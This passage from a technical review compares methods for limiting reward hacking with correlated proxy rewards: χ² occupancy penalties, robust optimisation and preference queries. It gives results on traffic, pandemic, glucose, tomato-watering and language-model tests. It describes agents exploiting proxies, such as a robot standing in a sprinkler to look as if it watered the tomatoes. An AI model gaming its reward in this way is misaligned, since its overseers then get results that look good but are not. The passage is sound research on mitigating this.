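with both occupancy measures scaled to add up to 1. Taking the worst case for the remainder gives

(T − T_base)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) [ (P − P_base)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²) ],

where T and P are average rewards per step and σ is each reward's standard deviation. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore subtract σ_proxy √(1 − r²) √χ² from the proxy return and maximise the result. A weaker correlation calls for a larger penalty.

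For the delivery robot, we can take the coin-tossing policy as the base and the blend at w = 0.40 as the proxy. The proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.994 if we include the delivered state, where both are 0. The correlation is this high because a delivery gives far more reward than anything else under both. The proxy is still hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, since its optimal policy, Detour, has a true return of 9, below the base policy's 9.09. For each unit of √χ², a change of policy raises the proxy reward by at most 0.027 standard deviations, while the penalty subtracts 0.109. The penalty therefore prevents the loss only by keeping the robot on the base policy, so the robot never reaches Direct, which has a true return of 10.

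The results in larger environments were more encouraging. Three of the five tests used Pan and colleagues' simulations. In the fourth, a robot waters tomatoes and earns extra proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. In the fifth, a language model was trained on a small reward model, and a larger reward model served as the true reward. Higher numbers are better in every test.

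| Test | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on action probabilities | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

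The usual penalty on action probabilities barely helped in two of the tests. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that over a long horizon, a small change in how often a policy takes an action can lead to very different states. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on state visits limits this drift directly.

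These results use the penalty coefficient that gave each method the highest true reward, and someone who can't measure the true reward can't choose the coefficient that way. The guarantee also requires the base policy to visit everything that the new policy visits. If the base policy always delivers directly, the guarantee doesn't cover what happens at the checkpoint.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the same assumption but train against the worst true reward that it allows. With both rewards rescaled as before, they maximise

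r × P − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²).

The extra P² makes the bound tighter because any part of the change in visits that shows up as higher proxy return cannot also come from the uncorrelated remainder.

The new method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five tests when scored on the worst reward with the assumed correlation, often by a large factor. Some advantage was likely, because the new method is trained to maximize this score. When scored on the actual true reward, it did better on the pandemic and glucose tests but worse on the other three. For example, it scored 8.24 on tomatoes, compared with 9.10 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method, and −750 on traffic, compared with −666. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features scored −675 on traffic.

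Choosing r turned out to be as hard as choosing a blend weight. On traffic, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9, and only 0.3 and 0.4 beat the base policy's −1,004. The lowest value, 0.1, gave −1,428. In theory, a low r should keep training near the base policy, so errors in estimating the occupancy measures may explain the poor result.

Liu and colleagues say that neither method has a principled way to choose r. They suggest starting with a moderate value, or labelling some state-action pairs with their true reward and calculating a confidence interval for the correlation. With 100 labelled pairs and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.63. A sparse true reward makes this harder, because all 100 pairs might have a true reward of 0, which would leave the correlation undefined.

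### Asking people to compare outcomes

All these methods use the proxy only to increase the true reward. But sometimes people care about both rewards and don't know how to weigh them, like the patients who had to balance symptoms against weight gain. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, find the weights by asking a person to choose between invented outcomes. If the reward is a weighted sum of n features, each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. When each question is chosen so that its plane cuts through the middle of the remaining region, finding the weights to a precision of ε takes on the order of n log(n/ε) questions.

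With two rewards, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range of w. The first question could be whether one unit of true return is worth more than one unit of proxy return, which separates weights below 1/2 from those above. Suppose a person's preferences correspond to w = 0.30. After three answers, the range is 0.25 to 0.375, which still includes the robot's critical weight of 1/3. The fourth answer narrows it to between 0.25 and 0.3125, where Direct is always optimal, so more precision wouldn't change the policy. Someone at w = 0.33, closer to the critical weight, would need to give eight answers.

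The method assumes that the reward is linear and that the person answers consistently. A single mistaken answer can permanently discard the correct weights, because later questions only distinguish among the weights that remain. Some invented outcomes may be impossible in the real environment or hard to imagine. Shi and Knox take their bound on the number of questions from earlier work on convex optimisation and report no experiments.

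Preference queries also can't choose a weight for a proxy that is useful only during training. If the robot's owner cares only about deliveries, honest answers always favour the higher true return, and the range of weights narrows toward w = 0. That weight matches what the owner wants, but it doesn't show how much proxy reward a struggling learner needs.
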